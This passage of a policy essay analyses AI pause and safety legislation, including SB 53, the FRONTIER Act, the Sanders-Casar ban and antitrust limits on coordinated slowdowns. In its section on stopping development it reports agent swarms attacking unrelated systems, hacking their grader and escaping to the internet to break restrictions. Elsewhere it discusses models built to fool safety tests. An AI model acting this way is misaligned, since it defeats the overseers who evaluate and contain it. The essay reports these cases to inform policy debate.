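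Christiano answered that good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He expected that halting a $10 trillion industry for years would lead people to put far more effort into the problem than usual, perhaps a thousand times more than a low-effort attempt. If they still couldn't solve it, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years.

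Those numbers can hold only if very hard problems account for a small share of the risk. If half of the unsolved cases still end in catastrophe, those cases can make up at most a fifth of the original risk for the total to fall tenfold. Someone who thinks that even an enormous effort would probably fail to solve alignment should therefore reject the estimate. The estimate also relies partly on a long worldwide halt, which many pause campaigners also want. Christiano thought that such a halt would be easier to get after governments had set good safety standards and seen strong evidence of danger. His main doubt was whether developers and governments would carry the policies out.

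He didn't think the remaining risk was acceptable either. He thought it reasonable to object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't being "responsible", and that a more pessimistic person might still expect at least a 10% risk of catastrophe with very good policies everywhere.

### What American laws and drafts would reward

In 2024, Karnofsky thought policymakers might be ready in about two years to turn tested commitments into regulations. Legislators have since written several texts that use parts of this idea. These texts differ in whether a developer gains anything by building better protections.

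California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with laws in New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, but no official can block a model for being dangerous. Each developer writes its own framework, so the state can penalize it for breaking its commitments, but the law doesn't set how strong those commitments must be. A company that fears the penalty could build better protections or commit to less.

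The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would involve the government more directly. The Department of Energy would have to set up its testing programme within 90 days, and developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1m per day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But the bill sets no score that a model must achieve, so a dangerous model would at first earn the same permission as a safe one. The bill's stated purpose, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to provide Congress with data for later decisions.

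This could change later. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the bill also requires a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, and that plan could include licensing. If developers expected a licence to depend on their test results, they would have a reason to start improving those results now.

The FRONTIER Act developed from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with the state laws. The Act's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each must hire a licensed outside verifier, which assesses whether the company's protections are adequate and can examine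 the company's records at any time. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and the developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before the order takes effect. A final order lasts 90 days and can continue only if the secretary finds danger again. Every order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. This text has the clearest exit condition of those compared here. If Tarn Labs received such an order because of its leaky filter, repairing the filter could end the order.

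The sponsors' summary describes no similar government power over a model whose protections are inadequate but whose danger isn't imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, makes the related criticism that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. These terms date from July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

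On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which sounds close to a safeguard requirement. The sponsors don't explain in the announcement whether a company that failed to show this would have to wait. The SAFE AI Act would let states set stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic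 risk.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours if it involves a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates criticized it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

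| Text | Main requirement | Who tests | Who can block a model | How a blocked developer can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | Nobody | No block to lift |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing before release | Department of Energy | The department, if the developer doesn't take part | Join the programme |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Framework and audits, plus a verifier for the largest developers | The developer and licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Meet the order's conditions, or show that the risk has passed |
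| SAFE AI Act, outline | Framework, incident reports and outside checks | The developer and outside reviewers | Federal government, if danger is serious and immediate | No conditions announced |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic outside evaluation | Registered evaluators | A federal court, if a listed risk is imminent | Presumably by persuading the court |

An emergency power gives developers a reason to invest in safety, though perhaps a weak one. Suppose an order would cost Tarn Labs $0.5bn, and its intensive safety programme would cut the chance of an order from 10% to 2%. The programme would save the company $40m on average, far less than the extra $800m the programme costs. Under the safeguard requirement in the earlier example, the same programme brought in an extra $2.5bn, because the company couldn't sell anything until it passed. None of the five texts clearly makes adequate protections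 a condition of every release, so the incentive argument for safeguard requirements gives them only limited support.

### Setting the outcome or the method

If Congress made protections a condition of release, it would have to decide how precisely to describe them. Critics argue that detailed rules discourage better methods. Suppose a law requires every developer to install a particular type of filter. A company that finds a way to remove the dangerous knowledge from its model must still pay for the filter and gets no credit for the better solution. Other companies then have little reason to look for one. The rule may also stay in force after attackers learn to beat the filter.

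*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, places safeguard requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a named procedure. Specific rules are clearer and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt more easily but leave companies less certain about what they must do. The paper recommends starting with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves.

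Part of the paper's reasoning is that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They are also best placed to hide the weaknesses of those practices, so whoever judges compliance with a broad principle needs enough expertise to question the practices. The paper therefore urges governments to build that expertise quickly. Without it, a company could meet the principle with a programme that only makes its model look safe.

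A requirement can be demanding without prescribing a method. Under Karnofsky's weapons rule, a company can use any combination of filters, training and monitoring that keeps a red team from getting the dangerous advice. This approach is harder to apply to the security of a model's weights, because one weakness can undo many good protections and a test may not find it. Karnofsky therefore suggested starting from guidelines by the research organisation RAND on the level of security needed against different attackers. A sensible rule might set outcomes for what a red team can test and require more specific practices for the rest.

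The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves methods open. Under the U.S. House bill text, verifiers propose their own benchmarks and must explain how they will keep them up to date. But developers must explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" practices. A new technique won't be widely accepted at first, so a cautious company might choose a familiar one even if it works less well.

The outcome that the bill requires is also a problem, because a developer's protections count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100bn and a 1% chance of causing $8 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $80bn, so the model passes. If the developer made the model twice as useful, it would still pass with a 2% chance of the same disaster. The developer could therefore meet the standard by improving the product instead of the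 protections. Karnofsky's standard doesn't allow this, because a more useful model still fails if a determined user can get the weapons advice.

The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful. A verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It also loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Anthropic's draft would not license evaluators, so they would not face this penalty.

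## The case for stopping development

Audits, red teams and licensed verifiers help only if someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Many people who want to stop development doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet, and they don't want companies to build more capable systems while researchers learn how.

Recent incidents have strengthened the case for stopping development. Amodei describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader judging their performance. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that one might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got onto the internet and were working together to break its restrictions, according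 to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Campaigners for a halt want more than the slower pace that Amodei proposes, partly because they don't know how much time is left. PauseAI borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were the earliest one possible. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and dangerous systems could arrive at any time in the next ten, a government that waits for clear evidence may start too late. PauseAI also expects the industry to spend more on lobbying against a pause as investment grows.

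Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noticed a double standard among AI safety researchers. They put enormous effort into technical problems that might be impossible to solve, but dismissed slowing down AI because coordination would be hard. She thought restraint was less radical than it sounded, because many countries already hold back valuable technologies, such as human genetic engineering, without explicit agreement.

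### Four replies to the incentive argument

In the worked example, a fixed-length ban gave Tarn Labs no reason to pay for safety work, because nothing the company did could shorten it. Supporters of a halt have several replies, which don't all justify the same kind of halt.

A halt can end when someone solves the safety problem. Besides the broad consensus described earlier, PauseAI gives another condition for resuming development, which is that provably safe AI has become possible to build. These could be very different standards. A consensus might form around strong but incomplete evidence, whereas nobody may ever prove that a general-purpose model is safe. If companies expect that no proof will ever come, the second condition gives them no more reason to do safety work than a permanent ban would.

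Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping advanced development but letting individual companies qualify for an exemption. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below today's frontier. They could build more powerful systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, prefers this to a permanent ban because it sets a high standard and gives companies an incentive to meet it. The proposal is effectively a conditional pause that starts immediately, so it keeps much of the reward for safety work, as long as companies think they can meet the standard.

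Supporters also argue that the commercial reward encourages the wrong behaviour. Amodei, who runs a company competing for that reward, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Suppose the first company to release a new kind of model earns $5bn and the second earns $2bn. Being first is worth an extra $3bn, so each company wants the safety programme that will satisfy the judge soonest, even if a slower one would make the model safer. The extra money also gives companies a reason to invest in persuading the judge. In the worked example, a cheap programme that fooled the judge was more profitable than the one that reduced the danger.

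PauseAI counts the loss of this reward as an advantage, because fewer people will build dangerous AI in secret if they can't sell it. But if companies can sell their models again when a halt ends, they will again be tempted to rush and to mislead the judge. The argument therefore supports a permanent ban, or a better judge, more than it supports a pause.

Governments and donors could also fund safety research directly. Grace suggests moving money from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them. She also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. So a large potential reward doesn't guarantee that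 anyone will do the work. The example should also worry supporters of a halt, because it shows that vital research can be neglected for a decade without funding. A halt would need a research budget from the start, and Sanders and Casar mentioned none when they announced their bill.

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that safety tests are presumably meant to stop companies from building systems that fail them. Required testing is then an alternative to stopping development only if developers can pass the tests. If none can, development still stops, but later, when models are more capable.

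Krueger also thinks that no existing set of tests could show that an AI system won't "go rogue", so an unsafe model might pass. Suppose nobody knows how to make a safe model, and each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If companies submit ten such models and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A larger reward for passing would attract more attempts and raise that chance.

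A reader of the essay replied that testing gives companies an incentive to improve safety, and that the best way to stop is to keep raising the standards as evidence of danger builds up. The reader agreed that a few tests can't establish safety, but concluded that companies should have to make a much stronger case. The reader also asked what would happen if companies spent half their resources on making that case, instead of the little they spend on safety now. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an effort would succeed. If it probably would, a ban removes a useful incentive, but if it almost certainly wouldn't, the incentive mainly leads to failed attempts and lets a few dangerous systems pass.

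### Is stopping easier to enforce than regulating?

Krueger thinks stopping AI development is an easier way than regulation to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, leaving aside the politics of getting governments to agree. He defines stopping as an international treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. Many people who accept the danger would settle for regulation because they think a halt is too hard to achieve. Krueger considers an agreement between the United States and China because he sees competition between them as the main obstacle to meaningful regulation.

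If the United States and China agreed to let AI development continue in certain approved directions, each would have to know where the other's chips are. Large data centres are easy to spot, but a government could divert a few chips at a time or build a secret factory. If a shipment were genuinely lost in the United States, China would have to trust the American explanation, or the agreement might collapse. As chips improve, a country also needs fewer of them to do something dangerous. If factories stop making chips, inspectors still have to find the old ones, but no new ones add to the problem.

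The countries must also agree on what the chips may do. They could allow existing models to run but forbid further training, which Krueger considers a form of stopping. Even that might not be enough, because people can make a model more powerful without training it, for example by giving it better tools. A government could restrict what users ask a model to do, but users might split a forbidden task into requests that look harmless.

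If the agreement allows new models, the countries need a way to decide which ones are safe. Developers can design an AI system to fool particular tests, and each government would favour tests that suit its own systems. The governments could require every model to pass both countries' tests, but Krueger suspects that fooling the other side's tests may be easier than writing tests nobody can fool. The two governments may also disagree about what counts as safe, and each decision that needs judgement could lead to another dispute.

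Krueger's most distinctive argument is that a country can break the agreement quickly if its data centres are still running. It can announce that it is leaving the treaty and use them however it likes. Training a more powerful model might take months, which is already a short time to settle a tense security dispute. Adjusting an existing model, or using it in a forbidden way, might take days or even seconds. If the chips and factories no longer exist, the country has to rebuild them first, which would probably give other governments years to negotiate before they had to consider war.

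Commenters questioned what "easier" covers. One argued that regulation fails in this account because a government decides to break its promise, which seems as political as refusing to sign a treaty. If the analysis can set politics aside, the commenter said, it could also assume that governments comply, and regulation would then be the better option because it keeps more of AI's benefits. Krueger called this a good point. He replied that he imagines a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but doesn't control how people behave afterwards, so the policy has to work even when people have reasons to cheat. He hadn't yet worked out to his satisfaction how powerful the wand should be.

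The commenter then noted that this makes the argument only about enforcement. Someone can consistently believe that regulation is harder to enforce but has advantages that outweigh this. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of adopting Krueger's treaty, which would work 90% of the time, and a 40% chance of adopting safety standards, which would work 20% of the time. Campaigning for the treaty would then succeed 4.5% of the time, and campaigning for standards 8%. If the chance of adopting the treaty were 10%, the treaty would be slightly better. Krueger's essay gives reasons to expect the treaty to work much better than standards, but choosing between them also requires estimating what governments will accept. He notes that critics often say international competition makes a pause impossible, so a treaty that solved the enforcement problem would also remove a political obstacle.

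The argument also depends on how complete the halt is. A pause that leaves the data centres standing offers little of the protection that a slow rebuild would provide. But dismantling them would weaken the incentive to solve the safety problem, because companies would have to rebuild before they could collect any reward. If rebuilding took five years and a company valued each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's, a $5bn reward would be worth about $3bn on the day the treaty ended, before counting the cost of new chips.

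### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines permanent bans, a pause and an approval system, which give developers quite different reasons to work on safety. The Act would not dismantle the chip supply chain.

The main ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers superintelligence. The bill's definition includes AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer can't escape the ban by showing that its system is safe, and Marcus points out that only Congress could lift it. People who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate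 death penalty".

The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis in a libertarian magazine, adds the ability to hack into computers and to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally.

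The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their description the bill would already outlaw leading models. This part of the bill does give developers a reason to change their models, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Presumably Tarn Labs could bring Tarn 5 within the law by removing its ability to attack waterworks. A filter probably wouldn't be enough, since the company's own staff could still have a model with the forbidden ability. The bill therefore rewards removing dangerous capabilities, but not learning to control a model that keeps them.

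Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems that take at least 10^25 operations to train. It would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition depends on what developers do, so the pause would last just as long whether or not they fixed their safety problems.

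Companies would then have to obtain a charter from the department before they could develop or sell advanced systems, according to Stan. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. This requirement would still give developers a reason to build good protections, provided that the department makes approval depend on them.

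| Part of the bill | When it ends | What a developer can earn through safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Only if Congress changes the law | Nothing |
| Ban on precursor traits | Only if Congress changes the law | Permission for a model that no longer has the trait |
| Pause on advanced AI | When the department has its staff and rules | Nothing until the pause ends |
| Charter and approval | No set end | Permission to build and sell, under rules the department has yet to write |

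The prospect of approval could also motivate some safety work during the pause. Suppose the department takes 18 months to get ready, and Tarn Labs needs four months to remove the waterworks ability. The company gains nothing by finishing in month 4, because it can't release the model before month 18. But if it waits for the rules before starting, it loses four more months of sales, or $400m at the earlier figure of $100m a month. Starting early means guessing what the rules will require, so if the company sees a 50% chance that its early work will count, the work is worth $200m on average. Draft rules published early in the pause would raise that figure.

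The exit condition gives companies more reason to influence the government than to show that their models are safe. They could help the department write good tests, or press it to adopt easy ones quickly. A president who opposed AI regulation could also prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, even if they wanted faster development. A president in a hurry to end the pause could hire quickly and issue weak rules.

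A bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 has the same kind of exit condition. It would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The draft text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2025 superintelligence statement and its exit condition, but ending the moratorium depends on Congress.

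Sanders and Casar argue that their bill holds companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and the sponsors accuse them of taking no meaningful steps to back this up. But those promises allowed a company to continue once it had the safeguards in place. The bill's pause would remove that option for every company, including any that had kept its promise.

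The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, Fortune reports, although several AI company employees support it. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the ban because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement. As Reason reports, he told a podcast in November that the country can't let it continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". The narrower bill could reward safety work that the current one doesn't if Congress let each developer show that it had such control, but the incentive would be as weak as under the current bill's pause if Congress made that judgement itself.

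### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Even a well-enforced pause might only postpone the danger. Chips could keep improving while companies were barred from training larger models, so developers might make several years' progress almost at once when the pause ended. Safety researchers would then have little time to study each new level of capability. Researchers call the computing power that builds up during a pause a hardware overhang.

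The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, quantified this. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given amount of money could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a developer could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. The increase would be much smaller after shorter pauses, at about 15% after six months and 74% after two years. These figures leave out better algorithms and any chips or money that companies save up during the pause.

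PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, though it sees strong arguments that one is unlikely. It would extend the pause to relevant improvements in hardware, algorithms and the ways people run models. It admits limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce, because governments can trace chips more easily than software. It also says nobody should restart development until they know how to build safe AI, including on the more advanced hardware.

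Belrose's jump happens if governments lift the pause all at once. They could instead raise the limit on training gradually, which would replace the pause with a pace limit. The Sanders-Casar bill might allow this, because the department would review development plans, but its sponsors don't describe a gradual restart. Krueger's treaty would avoid most of the problem by dismantling the chip supply chain, leaving little computing power to store up.

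### Would the work move elsewhere?

If one country pauses, another could take the lead. Marcus thinks a permanent ban only in the United States would guarantee that it fell behind. PauseAI accepts that national pauses might fail, and describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gains a lot from continuing while the whole world shares the risk. It therefore wants a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force.

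The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its pause would begin before any other country had agreed to stop. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to this. How much the timing matters depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States were a year ahead, it could pause for six months and still be ahead, but a two-year pause could use up its lead. Since the bill's pause has no fixed length, nobody can say in advance whether the United States would still be ahead when it ended.

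Developers might also work in secret. PauseAI thinks governments could detect large projects by tracking chip sales, because frontier training needs special buildings and enormous amounts of electricity. It expects that groups without state backing would need at least a decade longer than the big companies to gather enough resources. The reader who challenged Krueger argued that a pause would leave only rogue or secret developers, whereas safety testing keeps development with visible companies whose results others can check.

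Enforcement strong enough to prevent all this could also be dangerous. Belrose thought a successful global pause would very likely require something like a world government, and she put the chance of tyranny in that case at roughly 30–40%. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1–2%, so she considered the pause more dangerous than the risk it was meant to prevent. One critic replied that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. People who think misaligned AI is far more dangerous than Belrose does could accept her worry about tyranny and still want the pause.

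### Does safety research need stronger models?

A halt might slow the safety research that would allow it to end, if researchers learn mainly by studying powerful models. Belrose argued this in 2023, citing the field's history. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They relied on theory, philosophical argument and small experiments, and she thought this had achieved very little. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming accepted because nobody could test them.

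A critic answered that the failure of the older work doesn't show that the newer work is succeeding. Belrose considered it progress that developers had trained chatbots to be helpful and harmless. The critic thought this might only have taught the models to play a nicer character, without changing the goals that would matter in a more powerful system. If so, researchers with stronger models could produce more results and still be no closer to a solution.

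Amodei partly agrees with both sides. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

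This weakens Belrose's objection as it applies today. A halt on new training wouldn't take existing models away, and researchers still have plenty to learn from them. But Amodei's comparison also suggests a limit to what existing models can teach, since future models may fail in ways that today's can't. Shah's preference for a later pause follows the same logic. Grace lists a similar view among the objections to slowing down, that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. That strategy requires developers to know where the danger begins and to stop in time.

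PauseAI's answer is its exception for approved training runs, which would let researchers learn from larger systems. If nobody could assure that such runs were safe, PauseAI suggests trying to enhance human intelligence by other means, which would presumably take much longer. Approved runs would be most useful for studying problems that appear only in larger models, but training runs for those models may also be the hardest to declare safe in advance.

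The Sanders-Casar bill could create a more immediate problem for safety researchers. Its ban on models with precursor traits extends to possessing them, and its sponsors say today's models have some of those traits. Unless the department made an exception for research, they might lose the models that Amodei thinks would make extra time worthwhile.

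## The case for slowing every developer at once

A slower pace could give safety researchers more time without taking away the models they study. Its supporters want companies to keep building more capable systems, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The fullest statement of this position is in the two essays Amodei published in September and November 2026.

Anthropic had long argued that a company could invest heavily in safety and still compete at the frontier. In September, Amodei wrote that this investment was no longer enough. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that every developer should act as if the same thing had happened to it.

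### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take in order. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals.

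In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

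In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The principles give developers different reasons to do safety work.

| Principle | What the law would require | What better safety work earns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before training or internally using a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents | Nothing directly |
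| Testing and auditing | Pass through testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block dangerous models | A lower chance of a block |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Nothing directly, though good work becomes easier to prove |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Nothing, if the wait is the same for everyone |
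| Pacing the frontier | Stop at set capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match | Permission to continue |

The blocking power would cover training and internal use as well as release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to persuade a court. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness, so liability would still give companies a reason to do some safety work.

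### Why a developer rarely stops alone

Suppose Tarn Labs and an equally advanced rival each find a flaw in their newest model. As in the earlier example, being first is worth $5bn and being second is worth $2bn, so each can expect $3.5bn while they are level. Fixing the flaw takes two months and saves a company $1bn in later accident costs.

If both companies fix the flaw, they stay level and each can expect $4.5bn. If neither does, each can expect $3.5bn. A company that fixes it alone comes second and ends up with $3bn, while its rival gets $5bn. Whatever the rival does, Tarn Labs is $0.5bn better off skipping the fix. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it, and each ends up with $1bn less than if both had fixed it. Economists call this a collective action problem. A rule that made both companies fix the flaw would leave both richer.

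Falling behind also shrinks the reward for passing a safety test. In the earlier example, permission to continue was worth $5bn, and the intensive safety programme left Tarn Labs $1.7bn better off than the basic one. If the test applied only to Tarn Labs and a rival overtook it in the meantime, permission would be worth $2bn and the advantage would fall to $0.2bn.

Anthropic's own research institute, the Anthropic Institute, made a similar argument in an essay, writing that a lone pause would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses the essay. Felstead thinks the 2023 letter failed for this reason, since no lab could be confident that the others would stop too.

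Companies sometimes pause alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack by its agents had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But that pause followed a security breach at another company. A developer that pauses to fix a problem nobody else has noticed falls just as far behind its competitors, but faces much less outside pressure to pause.

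### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes it risky for rival developers to agree to slow down, even if they would all gain from doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

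A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. An engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

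The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. In the mildest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises few antitrust concerns but does not solve the race problem. In a stronger version, the companies agree to pause under set conditions. In another, a single auditor tests all their models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers the auditor version easier to defend than a direct agreement. Still, the commitments, checks and penalties that would make either version work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

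In the fourth version, the law requires the pause. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

The companies have reason to worry about lawsuits. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. Federal agencies have offered little guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the Biden administration withdrew the longstanding guidelines on collaboration between competitors just before it left office, and that the agencies began asking in February 2026 what might replace them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's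 antitrust division said he wanted to make sure AI companies didn't break the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, and another preferred regulation. An exemption would only allow companies to slow down, while a law could require it,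 even of a company that wanted to keep racing.

### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit without waiting for Congress. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security teams may still use it. Amodei proposes that the law set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

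Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

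Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff who used to make its models more capable now work on safety and security, and more than 100 others are joining them, Constantin reports. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The number shows that staff used the time for security work, but it doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

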